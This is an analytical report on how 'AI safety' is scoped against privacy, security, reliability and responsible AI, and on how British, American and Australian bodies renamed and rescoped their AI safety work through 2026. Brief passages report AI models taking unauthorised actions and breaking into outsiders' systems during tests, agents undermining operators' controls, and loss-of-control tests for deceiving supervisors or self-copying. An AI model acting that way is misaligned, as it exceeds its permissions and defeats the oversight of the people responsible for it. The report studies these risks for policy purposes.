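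In an addendum from September 2025, Cortés and colleagues say that European data protection law and American health privacy law have pushed developers towards narrower and older data. As a result, they say, models make things up, or developers fill the gaps with artificial data. They give no measurements, and developers have an obvious interest in blaming the law for their models' mistakes. If the claim is right, obeying privacy law sometimes makes a model less accurate, and putting both accuracy and compliance under "safety" doesn't settle which should take priority. The addendum also points out that using data may be legal without being socially responsible.

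### Privacy

A privacy leak can cost someone a job, a marriage or an insurance policy, so it is easy to count as a harm that AI safety should prevent. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2024), of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, build protection against leaks into their definition of safety in *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*. They treat an AI system as a function *S*: *X* → *Y*, which turns inputs *X* into outputs *Y*, and set two principles:

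- Output constraint: *Y* ∩ *Z*ᵢ = ∅ for every *i*, where each *Z*ᵢ is a class of prohibited outputs. Leaked personal data is one class, and false statements and toxic language are others.
- Runtime constraint: at each time *t*, the system must meet a set of requirements *R*ₜ, for instance that it explain its decision or pass the case to a person.

No chatbot could satisfy the output constraint if it is taken literally, since *Y* contains everything the model might ever produce and a single forbidden sentence would break the constraint. In practice, the survey suggests measuring rates, such as how often a model gives out personal information. It also suggests testing for membership inference, in which an attacker who already has someone's record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it, often by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. If the training data came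 only from patients at an HIV clinic, confirming that someone's record was included reveals a diagnosis even if the model never repeats the record.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security*, by contrast, treats protecting patients' data as a job for security, because thieves want the data. But data can also leak by accident. Salesforce gives the example of an employee who uploads a confidential product plan to a public chatbot for a summary, after which the plan may turn up in the chatbot's answers to other people. Someone who sorts failures by intent would have to call this a safety failure, because the employee means no harm. The plan is also a trade secret rather than personal information, which suggests that when vendors promise "privacy" they partly mean keeping companies' secrets.

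The fit is worse for data that someone collects unlawfully but never leaks. Say a company copies a photographer's family pictures from the web without asking, and trains an image model that never reproduces them. Under Chen and colleagues' principles, the model has produced no forbidden output. The runtime requirements apply while the system operates, so they don't cover copying that happened before. The survey says in general terms that AI should respect the privacy of "data owners", but its only specific privacy condition is about leakage. A separate condition on the integrity of training data requires that nobody has poisoned or contaminated it, and pictures copied without permission can meet that condition.

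A rule against training on data without permission would be an odd safety rule, because testing the model could not show whether the company had obeyed it. A test might reveal that a photographer's pictures were in the training data, but only the company's records can show whether the photographer had agreed. In this case, a person's privacy depends more on data governance than on safety testing.

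Protecting privacy can also make other harms harder to find. Salesforce recommends "zero-retention" policies, under which the AI provider does not store what users type and so can't search it later for signs that a customer was planning a fraud. Salesforce also advises companies to keep detailed audit logs, which help if an employee commits the fraud but not if the company itself does.

### Security

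Researchers who separate safety from security usually do so by whether the harm is intended. *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, by Zhiqiang Lin, Huan Sun and Ness Shroff, defines a safe system as one that avoids unintended harm even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain, and a secure system as one that prevents attackers from reading confidential information, tampering with it or disabling the system.

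A standard example from cryptography shows why the difference between noise and an attacker matters. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line, along with a checksum, CRC(*m*), a short number computed from the message. Bob receives *m*′, computes CRC(*m*′) and checks that it matches the number Alice sent. If noise has garbled the message, the numbers will almost certainly differ. But if an enemy, Eve, replaces the message with her own, she can compute a new checksum for it, and Bob won't notice. To stop her, Alice needs a code that also depends on a secret key *k*, written MAC(*m*, *k*), which Eve can't compute without the key. The message is altered in both cases, but a defence against noise fails against someone who knows how the defence works.

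A chatbot filter's failure rate can likewise be low enough to reassure someone worried about accidents but too high for someone who expects attacks. If a harmful request gets past the filter once in a thousand wordings, an ordinary user who types such a request will almost never receive a harmful answer. An attacker who tries a thousand wordings will receive at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, even if she learns nothing from her failures.

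Because the methods differ, the two fields also need people with different skills. Sidhpurwala and colleagues say that security teams have historically lacked some of the skills AI safety needs, and that people who have them tend to work in the trust and privacy teams of social media platforms. They also say that security flaws are present at release and need quick repair, whereas a safety hazard may emerge years later, as people's views of what is acceptable change. That distinction is too neat, since a chatbot that gains access to its user's email acquires weaknesses it didn't have at release. More convincingly, they recommend separate procedures for the two kinds of problem within a single risk programme, because a trick that gets past a model's security may result in toxic answers or exposed medical records, and neither team alone would see the whole problem.

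The main argument for putting security under safety is that nobody should call an insecure system safe. A crash caused by a hacker injures a car's passengers just as an accidental crash would. Lin, Sun and Shroff agree that security is often a precondition of safety, and add that attackers can target the safety measures themselves. Someone who disables an emergency stop also removes protection against accidents. They still accept that a self-driving car may be "safe under normal conditions" while being vulnerable to remote hacking.

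If a manufacturer tells a passenger that a car is safe, she will take this to cover the roads she will actually travel on, where hackers can attack the car. So when "safe" is a promise to the public, it should imply "secure enough" wherever attacks are likely. A program on a machine with no outside connections may need much less security.

This doesn't make AI security a branch of AI safety. A car also needs sound steel, and nobody files metallurgy under road safety. Some security work also protects interests that have little to do with safety. Lin, Sun and Shroff include the theft of a company's model, which may be a disaster for the company and hurt nobody else. (It is another matter if the model could help someone build a weapon and the thief strips out its safeguards.)

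Sorting by intent is also difficult because more than one person's intentions are involved. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to poison someone, without trying to trick it, and it tells him. He meant harm, but the chatbot's makers did not. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* lists "inherently harmful instructions" as a safety matter and "intentional misuse" as a security matter, so the poisoning case falls under both. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, a survey of the evidence by 96 experts, avoids this problem by including use for "nefarious purposes" in its definition of safety and reserving "security" for resilience against technical interference.

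Dobbe has a different objection to the word "unintended". The International AI Safety Report warns that a malfunctioning system can do harm even when its users mean none. But once developers know how a system malfunctions, they can foresee the harm, whether or not users can. Describing the harm by what users intended shifts responsibility to people who had no realistic chance of spotting the fault. Dobbe borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for this, because the user absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

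Some languages barely distinguish safety from security. The German word *Sicherheit*, for example, means both. Cortés and colleagues note that "safety" covers different things across languages and cultures, and they count such mismatches among the obstacles to international cooperation.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association that trains and certifies people in computer security, used "AI safety" for work that was largely about security. Its AI Safety Initiative produced more than 30 research papers, a catalogue of controls and a professional certificate called Trusted AI Safety Expert. In March 2026 it announced a new foundation, CSAI, as the "next evolution" of this initiative, devoted exclusively to "AI security and safety" (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Most of CSAI's programmes concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and cover how agents identify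 themselves, what they have permission to do and how to record their weaknesses. One project is about existential threats from future AI.

The announcement does not define AI safety. In August 2026, the foundation's page, the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation*, used the phrase "AI security & safety", again with security first. The new name describes the work better than the old one. But the certificate still has "AI Safety" in its title, so an employer who hires a Trusted AI Safety Expert should ask what the training covered.

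### Reliability

Chen and colleagues treat functional reliability as a foundation of trustworthy AI and hence of AI safety. They mention the technology site CNET, which published personal finance articles written by AI and later found factual errors in more than half of them. The International AI Safety Report lists reliability problems alongside bias and loss of control among the risks from malfunctions. Cortés and colleagues want people who report AI incidents to use engineering measures such as the mean time between failures.

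Dobbe thinks much of the field has mistaken reliability for safety. The criticism comes from system safety, a discipline that has dealt for decades with dangerous machinery controlled by software. Its pioneer, Nancy Leveson, considers the confusion one of the most persistent errors in the subject. A single component, such as an AI model, can be reliable, but safety is a property of the whole system, including the users, the operators, their instructions and the organisation around them. The International AI Safety Report concludes that no current method can "reliably prevent even overtly unsafe actions" by a model, which Dobbe sees as a statement about a component.

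Dobbe makes two claims about how the properties come apart:

- High reliability is not sufficient for safety. A facial recognition system that works perfectly lets whoever controls it persecute a minority more efficiently.
- High reliability is not necessary for safety. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but crews can update them with live measurements, and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather.

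Someone who defines safety by unintended harm could dismiss the facial recognition example, which involves malicious use, but would find it harder to dismiss Leveson's point about accidents. She holds that many accidents happen in systems where every component works as specified. In a warehouse, for example, one program might turn off the lights in an aisle after ten minutes without movement, while another sends robots down any aisle where the cameras show nobody. If a worker stands still for ten minutes to count stock, the lights go out, the cameras no longer show him, and a robot arrives at full speed. Programming the robots to avoid dark aisles would prevent the accident, but testing either program more thoroughly would not, because both worked as specified.

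A system can also be unreliable but safe if it fails by stopping. Similarly, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues recommend that a system given an input unlike anything in its training data should warn the user that it has little basis for an answer, or decline to give one. For example, one program that identifies mushrooms from photographs might answer all 1,000 queries and call ten poisonous mushrooms edible. Another might decline 600 of those queries and make the same mistake once in the other 400. The second program is much less reliable as a service because it declines most queries, but it is safer because it could poison at most one person, while the first could poison ten.

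This works only if stopping is harmless. An unsure mushroom picker can throw the mushroom away, but an unsure pilot can't switch off the engines in mid-air. Someone may die if a program that answers emergency calls declines to answer. Whether stopping is safe depends on what the people around the system can do next, which supports Dobbe's view that one must examine the whole arrangement.

Dobbe concludes from this that AI models cannot be safe in isolation and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. On this view, a claim that a general-purpose model is safe refers to nothing definite, because the model has no fixed setting. Techniques that adjust a finished model, such as training it on people's ratings of its answers, may make it more reliable but can't establish that it is safe. For dangerous work, Dobbe often prefers simpler models or no AI at all.

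The conclusion is right about certificates but less convincing about comparisons. The models Anthropic tested in the same simulated break-in differed widely in how often they did severe harm, and a company would want to know that before building on them. Dobbe could accept this and call it a difference in reliability, which may be a rough guide to safety. The dispute would then be partly about wording, which matters because a customer who reads "safe" on a model's test report may conclude that there is nothing left to check.

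MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes standard tests for AI, has changed the wording of such a report. In October 2023, *Forming an AI Safety Working Group at MLC* (Kanter, 2023) announced the consortium's AI Safety working group and named toxicity, misinformation and bias among the risks. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) describes the group's first product, which covered adults chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. The benchmark sorted hazards into 13 categories and had tests for seven of them. Its hypothetical users were typical, malicious or vulnerable, so MLCommons was not using intent to separate safety from security.

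By December 2024 the "AI Safety" group had become the "AI Risk and Reliability" group, which released version 1.0 of its benchmark, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). The benchmark's title had also changed, to *AILuminate*, a "risk and reliability" benchmark that grades systems on five levels from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*, the group's current web page, still gives its mission as organising "AI safety benchmarks", but it doesn't define AI safety or give a reason for the change of name. The group includes staff from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, whose products such tests may cover.

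"Reliability" is a more modest label for the benchmark than "safety", and probably a more accurate one, though the change might alarm someone who has read Dobbe. The benchmark grades a model's reply to a single message, and on Dobbe's own account that is a fact about a component.

### Responsible AI as the whole and as a part

Responsible AI differs from the other items because many organisations treat safety as part of it, as Microsoft does in its six principles. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues list the seven requirements in the European guidelines for trustworthy AI: "technical robustness and safety", privacy and data governance, fairness, transparency, accountability, human oversight, and the wellbeing of society and the environment. When the OECD updated its AI principles in 2024, it kept "robustness, security and safety" as a single item. *The Big Picture*, a commercial course for programmers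 from Educative, calls AI safety one of the "pillars that hold up the responsible AI umbrella" and defines it as preventing unintentional harm.

Chen and colleagues reverse the order. They define AI safety as the science, techniques and tools that ensure a system satisfies three things:

- Trustworthy AI: the system functions as intended, withstands disturbance and operates securely.
- Responsible AI: the system is fair, transparent and accountable, and respects privacy.
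- Ecosystemic safe AI: the system does no harm across the network of companies and users that depend on shared models. This includes preventing disinformation and misuse.

The survey also says that responsible AI includes the scope of trustworthy AI, and that ecosystemic safe AI includes the scope of responsible AI. If so, a system that meets the ecosystemic condition meets all three conditions, and AI safety is just another name for ecosystemic safe AI. Elsewhere, the survey treats the three as separate layers with separate lists of problems, which seems to be the intended meaning.

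The two orders are less contradictory than they look, because "safety" has a different meaning in each. On Microsoft's list it means roughly that the product works properly and doesn't hurt people by accident. For Chen and colleagues it means that the product meets every reasonable demand. One could hold both views at once:

safety (narrow) ⊂ responsible AI ⊂ safety (wide)

The right-hand side is harder to accept than the left because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini pointed out, people want transparency and accountability partly for reasons other than preventing harm. Chen and colleagues don't argue otherwise. They include transparency by making it a runtime requirement, so a system is unsafe if it fails to explain itself when the rules say it must. But any demand can become a runtime requirement, including a demand that the program greet customers by name, so the principles provide a way to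 write demands down without determining which ones concern safety.

Vendors place responsible AI under AI safety or AI safety under responsible AI, sometimes doing both on one page. IBM's web page *What Is AI Safety?* counts ethical frameworks covering fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy among AI safety measures, which places most of responsible AI under safety. It lists cybersecurity among the risks that AI safety deals with and "security protocols" among the remedies, but then calls AI security "related but distinct". IBM sells software and consulting for AI governance, and a buyer with any of these concerns is a possible customer, so it gains nothing by drawing sharp boundaries. Credo AI does the reverse, treating safety documents as evidence of responsible AI. The Australian government avoided choosing between the labels in October 2025, when it replaced its Voluntary AI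 Safety Standard with guidance on "safe and responsible AI governance", according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Terms and definitions*.

Which order a company adopts can affect what it does first. If safety is one principle among six, it has the same standing as inclusiveness or transparency, and nobody has to justify work on fairness by showing that it prevents injuries. But good marks elsewhere can hide a bad mark for safety. A product that scores five out of five on the other five principles and zero on safety still averages about 4.2. A manager who sees only that average might approve a product that a sensible reviewer would reject after seeing all six scores.

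If safety is the whole, the natural question about every item is how bad the harm would be. Chen and colleagues rate 14 conditions by severity and by controllability, meaning how far developers can manage the problem. These are some of the ratings:

| Condition | Layer | Severity | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | Trustworthy | Medium | High |
| Integrity of training data | Trustworthy | High | Medium |
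| Little bias or toxicity | Responsible | Medium | Medium |
| No privacy leaks | Responsible | High | Medium |
| Transparency and explanation | Responsible | Medium | Medium |
| Resistance to misuse | Ecosystemic | High | Low |
| Alignment across the ecosystem | Ecosystemic | High | Very low |

Only three of the 14 conditions are rated below high severity, and two of them, bias and transparency, are central to most accounts of responsible AI. All five ecosystemic conditions are rated high. A funder who went by severity alone would fund ways of labelling AI-generated pictures before work on biased decisions. Chen and colleagues do not recommend this, and a funder could equally well start with the problems that developers can control. Still, moving fairness under safety has changed it from a principle in its own right into a harm of medium severity.

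The ratings are questionable because each covers a whole category, while the harm depends on how a system is used, a point in line with Dobbe's argument. Incorrect output is rated medium severity, but a wrong answer about a drug can do far more harm than one about a film. A biased program may likewise do much more damage when it decides who gets a loan than when it recommends music. The ratings also do little to rank the conditions, since 11 of the 14 share the top rating.

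Chen and colleagues cover accountability less fully than fairness. They name it in their definition of responsible AI, but it has no row of its own among the 14 conditions. The closest they come is a suggested measurement, under transparency, of how completely a system keeps logs for auditors. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, by contrast, make accountability, together with auditability, the defining feature of a responsible AI system. They say such a system must ensure both throughout its design, development and use, according to its specifications and the regulations that apply. Chen and colleagues, who place responsible AI under safety, probably give accountability so little space because it is hard to describe as a property of outputs, since whether anyone answers for a bad decision depends on contracts, courts and managers.

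The definition that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues prefer has the opposite weakness, because it depends on what regulations require. By their account, the European Act generally places no obligations on recommendation systems and spam filters, although companies may adopt voluntary codes. A firm could therefore call a recommendation system responsible with very little effort, even if the system steers teenagers towards videos about starving themselves. People who care about harm will want to know the system's effects whatever the law says, which is a good reason not to treat safety as part of responsible AI under that definition.

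Cortés and colleagues recommend that governments bridge the "AI safety" and "AI fairness" agendas instead of placing one under the other. They argue that safety work cannot succeed if it ignores human rights, and that measures of risk should include harm to individuals as well as to society. A government institute that followed this advice could test a model for both bias and hacking ability without first deciding which label contains the other.

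## How governments have set and changed the scope of AI safety

In November 2023 the British government set up an institute to test advanced AI models for bias as well as for hacking ability. Fifteen months later it renamed the institute and removed bias from the things it tests for. The United States has renamed its institute twice, Australia has retitled its standard, and the international summits on AI have dropped "safety" from their titles. Ministers tend to present a new name as a fresh start or as no change, and sometimes as both in the same press release. The lists of tasks in official documents are a better guide to what changed than these announcements, and the institutes' later work is a better guide than either.

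### Britain's wide definition and narrow agenda

Before the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK government published a short introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). It acknowledged that "AI safety" had no universally agreed definition and proposed "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". These harms could be deliberate or accidental, could affect one person or the whole world, and could be physical, psychological, economic or of some other kind. This definition is very close to the aim rule that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defended two years later.

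The government defined safety broadly but limited the summit to two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as using AI to prepare a biological attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that are not aligned with their makers' values and intentions. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to each country's own policies and to bodies already working on them, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. Its stated reason was to avoid duplicating work, and the event had room for only about 100 participants.

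Limiting the AI Safety Summit to two risks was a sensible way to divide labour, and it doesn't imply that bias has nothing to do with safety. But far more people read a title than a note on scope, so many probably concluded from the summit that AI safety consists of those two risks.

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that officials prepared for the summit but did not present as policy, has a broader scope. It sorts the risks of the most capable general-purpose models into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Societal harms include job losses, bias and the decline in the quality of public information. The groups overlap, since false information appears under societal harms when it is unintentional and under misuse when it is deliberate. The section on loss of control begins with systems already in use, such as recommendation algorithms that lead people to extremist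 material and medical algorithms that suggest the wrong prescription.

The paper also describes discrimination as "a kind of alignment problem", because a biased system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. By that reasoning, bias falls under loss of control, one of the summit's own subjects, and leaving it to other forums was a matter of convenience. But the reasoning does not cover intentional discrimination. If a landlord wants a program that screens out families with children and gets one, the program does what he intended, and the families still suffer discrimination.

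Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It lists ten matters that need attention: human rights, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, regulation, safety, human oversight, ethics, bias mitigation, and privacy and data protection. Safety is one of the ten, much as it is one of six on Microsoft's list of responsible AI principles. The declaration then covers "particular safety risks" from the most capable models, namely misuse and problems of control, with cybersecurity and biotechnology as the areas of greatest concern.

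The signatories called everything on the longer list "critically important", but they made their practical commitments, on shared research, safety testing and common measures of risk, in the agenda for the most capable models. Anyone can therefore quote the declaration to support either a wide or a narrow meaning of safety. They also promised "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible AI that is safe", a phrase that combines most of the available labels.

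### What the first institute was for

The British institute opened on the summit's second day with a much wider remit than the summit's. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised that it would explore "all the risks", social harms among them. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its founding paper, names four areas for early tests:

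- Dual-use capabilities: whether a model would help criminals and attackers, for instance with cybercrime, chemical or biological weapons, or large disinformation campaigns.
- Societal impacts: psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination, and effects on democracy and on trust in institutions.
- System safety and security: how well a model's safeguards hold up when people try to break them.
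- Loss of control: whether a model can deceive the people supervising it, copy itself, or adapt when they try to intervene.

The British government wrote that "both AI safety and security are in scope". It planned for the AI Safety Institute's tests of societal impact to build on existing British work, including two responsible AI programmes, BRAID and Responsible AI UK. The institute took up the work on societal impacts, and announced in its third progress report that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, was joining to lead it.

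The institute's remit covered many subjects but gave it few powers. It was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe", and had no say in whether a company released a model. When a body can only measure and advise, a government gives up little by adding bias to its remit or later removing it.

### The American version of the same months

On the first day of the summit, Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, proposed in a speech at the US embassy in London that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions (Harris 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She described an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and a young father who goes to prison because facial recognition misidentified him. She asked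 whether each case was not existential for the people affected.

Harris's question is moving, but it stretches "existential" from the fate of humanity to the ruin of one household. It is a good argument for attending to both, though it doesn't help an official with a fixed budget choose between them. In the same speech, she announced the US AI Safety Institute, whose job was to write standards for testing "the safety of AI models for public use", a narrower task than her definition suggested.

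President Biden had signed an executive order two days earlier. Coleman and colleagues count it among the official documents that use "AI safety" as an umbrella term. But the full text in the Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets out eight principles, the first of which is that AI must be "safe and secure". Equity and civil rights, privacy, consumer protection and support for workers each have their own principle, so on paper they are separate from safety rather than part of it.

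The order's definitions blur the line between safety and bias. It defines red-teaming as a search for flaws, and its examples include "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so a company that red-teams its model for safety would be looking for bias too. The order also singles out "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such risks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception.

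Those three examples are close to the subjects of the British summit. The two governments' positions therefore differed less than their speeches did, since both combined a broad idea of harm with a short list of dangers from the most capable models. The main difference was that Britain sent bias and automation to other forums, while the American order set out separate principles for them and directed federal agencies to follow those principles.

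The broadest official statement came the following May from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts that advised the president on AI. Its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) calls AI safety "expansive" and includes simple and advanced programs, near-term and long-term risks, and both discrimination and weapons. The committee urged the US AI Safety Institute to take the same view. The committee's members came from universities, trade unions, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce and Anthropic, so support for the broad meaning was not limited to the industry's critics.

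The committee's best example is a self-driving car that fails to recognise people with darker skin as pedestrians. This bias causes a road accident, so it counts as a safety problem even if safety covers only physical injury. The committee also reported that 86% of the evaluations of generative AI in one survey measured what a system could do, and not how people used it or how it affected society, so most testing was still narrower than a wide definition of safety. The committee could only make recommendations, and the institute it was advising had a new name within about a year.

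### Summits without the word

The countries at Bletchley had looked forward to "future international AI Safety Summits", but the next two meetings were called the AI Seoul Summit, in May 2024, and the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The summits dropped "safety" from their title at Seoul, before their agenda changed. According to the US Department of Commerce, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo used the opening of the Seoul meeting to present a strategy for the US AI Safety Institute and announce plans for a global network of AI safety institutes, which was to meet in the San Francisco area. The bodies doing the work still had "safety" in their names. The Paris title is even less informative about scope, because "action" does not name a subject, and a summit with that title could discuss biological weapons, jobs or investment.

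### From Safety Institute to Security Institute

On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, attributes the new name to the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". These are the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse.

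In the same press release, the government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and quoted Kyle as saying that its work "won't change". In a statement to the UK Parliament, Kyle said the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chairman, likewise said it had focused on security from the start.

None of this fits the founding paper, which lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects of early tests. It may fit the staff's actual work, since the institute may have spent most of its first year on weapons and hacking, but then Kyle and Hogarth should have said that the institute had dropped a plan. The mention of free speech is odder still, because the government was ruling out a subject that does not appear among the founding paper's four areas for testing. It makes more sense as a reassurance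 to people who suspected the institute of policing opinions, although Kyle did not put it that way.

Kyle (2025) gave his reasons ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the name matched what the public expects of such a body, and that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. Other parts of his department would handle bias, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme that supports the development of remedies for discrimination, and through work to check that the economy adopts AI "safely and responsibly".

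As in 2023, the government did not deny that bias matters but gave the work to somebody else. The founding paper had promised that a government body would test the most advanced models for bias, but neither of the programmes in Kyle's letter, as he describes them, includes such testing. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether any plan remained to address these harms.

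Both sides appealed to the International AI Safety Report of 2025. Kyle cited its warning that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's statement, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, cited its finding that AI can amplify social and political biases, which can lead to discrimination. Both described the report accurately. Such a broad report can show that a risk is real, but it can't determine which institute should handle it.

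The institute kept working on loss of control, although the press release does not mention it. In the summer of 2026 its testers gave a Claude model access to the internet and found it taking unauthorised actions. Lin, Sun and Shroff, who define security by the presence of an adversary, would call this a safety test because no attacker was involved. In British official usage, "security" now includes some of what most researchers mean by "safety".

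Bias was the only topic the government announced it was dropping. The founding paper also covered privacy harms and psychological effects, but neither the press release nor the letter mentions them. Democracy now appears only as a target of deliberate attack, in Kyle's reference to people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". The original institute would have been interested in a chatbot that mistakenly gave thousands of voters the wrong polling date, but it is hard to say which team would study it now. By May 2025, when the institute published a research agenda, its stated mission was to understand "the most serious risks", according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025).

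Most of the work stayed the same under the new name, but the government added ordinary crime to its scope and removed a promise about bias.

### Three names for the American institute

On 3 June 2025, the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would make voluntary agreements with AI companies, test their models for dangers to national security, and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, search foreign models for hidden backdoors, and defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"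 by other governments.

The two countries' official lists compare as follows. "Not mentioned" means only that the subject does not appear in the announcement, and staff may still have worked on it.

| Subject | Bletchley summit, 2023 | UK institute, November 2023 | UK institute, February 2025 | US centre, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Kyle's letter | Not mentioned |
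| Fraud and child abuse images | Not mentioned | Partly, as cybercrime | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Bias and discrimination | Left to other bodies | Yes | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Privacy harms | Named in the declaration, but outside its agenda for the most capable models | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Misinformation and effects on democracy | Left to other bodies | Yes | Only as attacks on institutions | Only as foreign influence |

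American observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an advocacy group's response, MacKenzie described the new centre as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". A month later, Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness".

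The institute's task list includes work that fits each definition of AI safety, whether by aim, severity, method or list. Companies had already agreed under Biden to share details of their models with the institute, and that arrangement continued. But the list also includes defending American firms against foreign regulators, which fits none of these definitions unless a list-based one names it. The American change was more than a new label. It kept the tests that concern national security, added commercial duties, and left out the wide remit that the advisory committee had recommended a year earlier.

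In 2025 the word "demonstrable" seemed to exclude AI systems that escape their operators' control. Cyberattacks and chemical weapons had a history, but such escapes were still largely laboratory findings. In the summer of 2026, models from several companies got into outsiders' computer systems during tests. That October the centre, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for such cases. The practices cover AI agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Under the practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained it before letting the agents resume, and notify the government.

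The centre had resumed work on loss of control without announcing a change in scope, presumably because nobody could still call the risk hypothetical. A researcher from the 2015 community would recognise the ten practices as AI safety, though the centre had dropped the word "safety" sixteen months before.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the centre's third name. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the order, explains it as an attempt to improve the public's poor opinion of the technology.

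This renaming changed only the label. The order defines the new term as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, in a clause quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. Biden's 2023 order used the same legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. "Super intelligence" therefore now officially includes even a program that predicts late library books. The definition may change, because the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new one for Congress to enact, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

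In ordinary usage, superintelligence means an intellect that surpasses the best human minds. Much of the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics has been about the difference between such a system and today's hiring software. Under the order, a federal memo on "the risks of SI" could be about either. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December, even though Trump has said that anyone who does not use the new term is "the enemy".

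Changes in publishing, leadership and oversight affected the centre's work more than its changes of name did. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed. Members of Congress were asking why in August, before the centre got its third name. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said staff now also report informally to a White House office. Some people think this will give the centre more influence and money, while others fear that the White House could tone down findings that embarrass the industry.

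The centre's remit matters less than usual in these conditions, because testing for every harm on Harris's spectrum would not help the man who lost his healthcare plan if the centre published nothing.

Presidents can rename and redirect such bodies at will, so a lasting American definition would have to come from Congress. After the November 2026 elections, the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, called on the incoming Congress to set AI safety standards. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reports that the coalition hopes for more attention to consumer protection and access to AI's benefits once Democrats take the majority in January. Biden's order had listed consumer protection and safety as separate principles. A statute that included consumer protection in AI safety would bring the term much closer to the advisory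 committee's definition than to Lutnick's.

### Australia, Japan and China

Australia has not followed the British and American path. On 21 October 2025, its Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the Guidance for AI Adoption, which it describes as an "updated and simplified" version of its Voluntary AI Safety Standard. The department dropped "safety" from the title but kept bias in scope. The glossary of some 50 terms has entries for bias, fairness and transparency but none for safety, security or privacy. It defines responsible AI as developing and using AI to benefit individuals, groups and society, "while minimising the risk of negative consequences".

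On that definition, preventing harm is half of responsible AI, so the Australian government has in effect made safety part of responsible AI without defining safety. Australia gave up the title but kept the fairness work, which Britain dropped while keeping the severe harms. For Australian companies, probably only the presentation has changed, since the government offers both documents as guidance and calls the newer one a development of the older.

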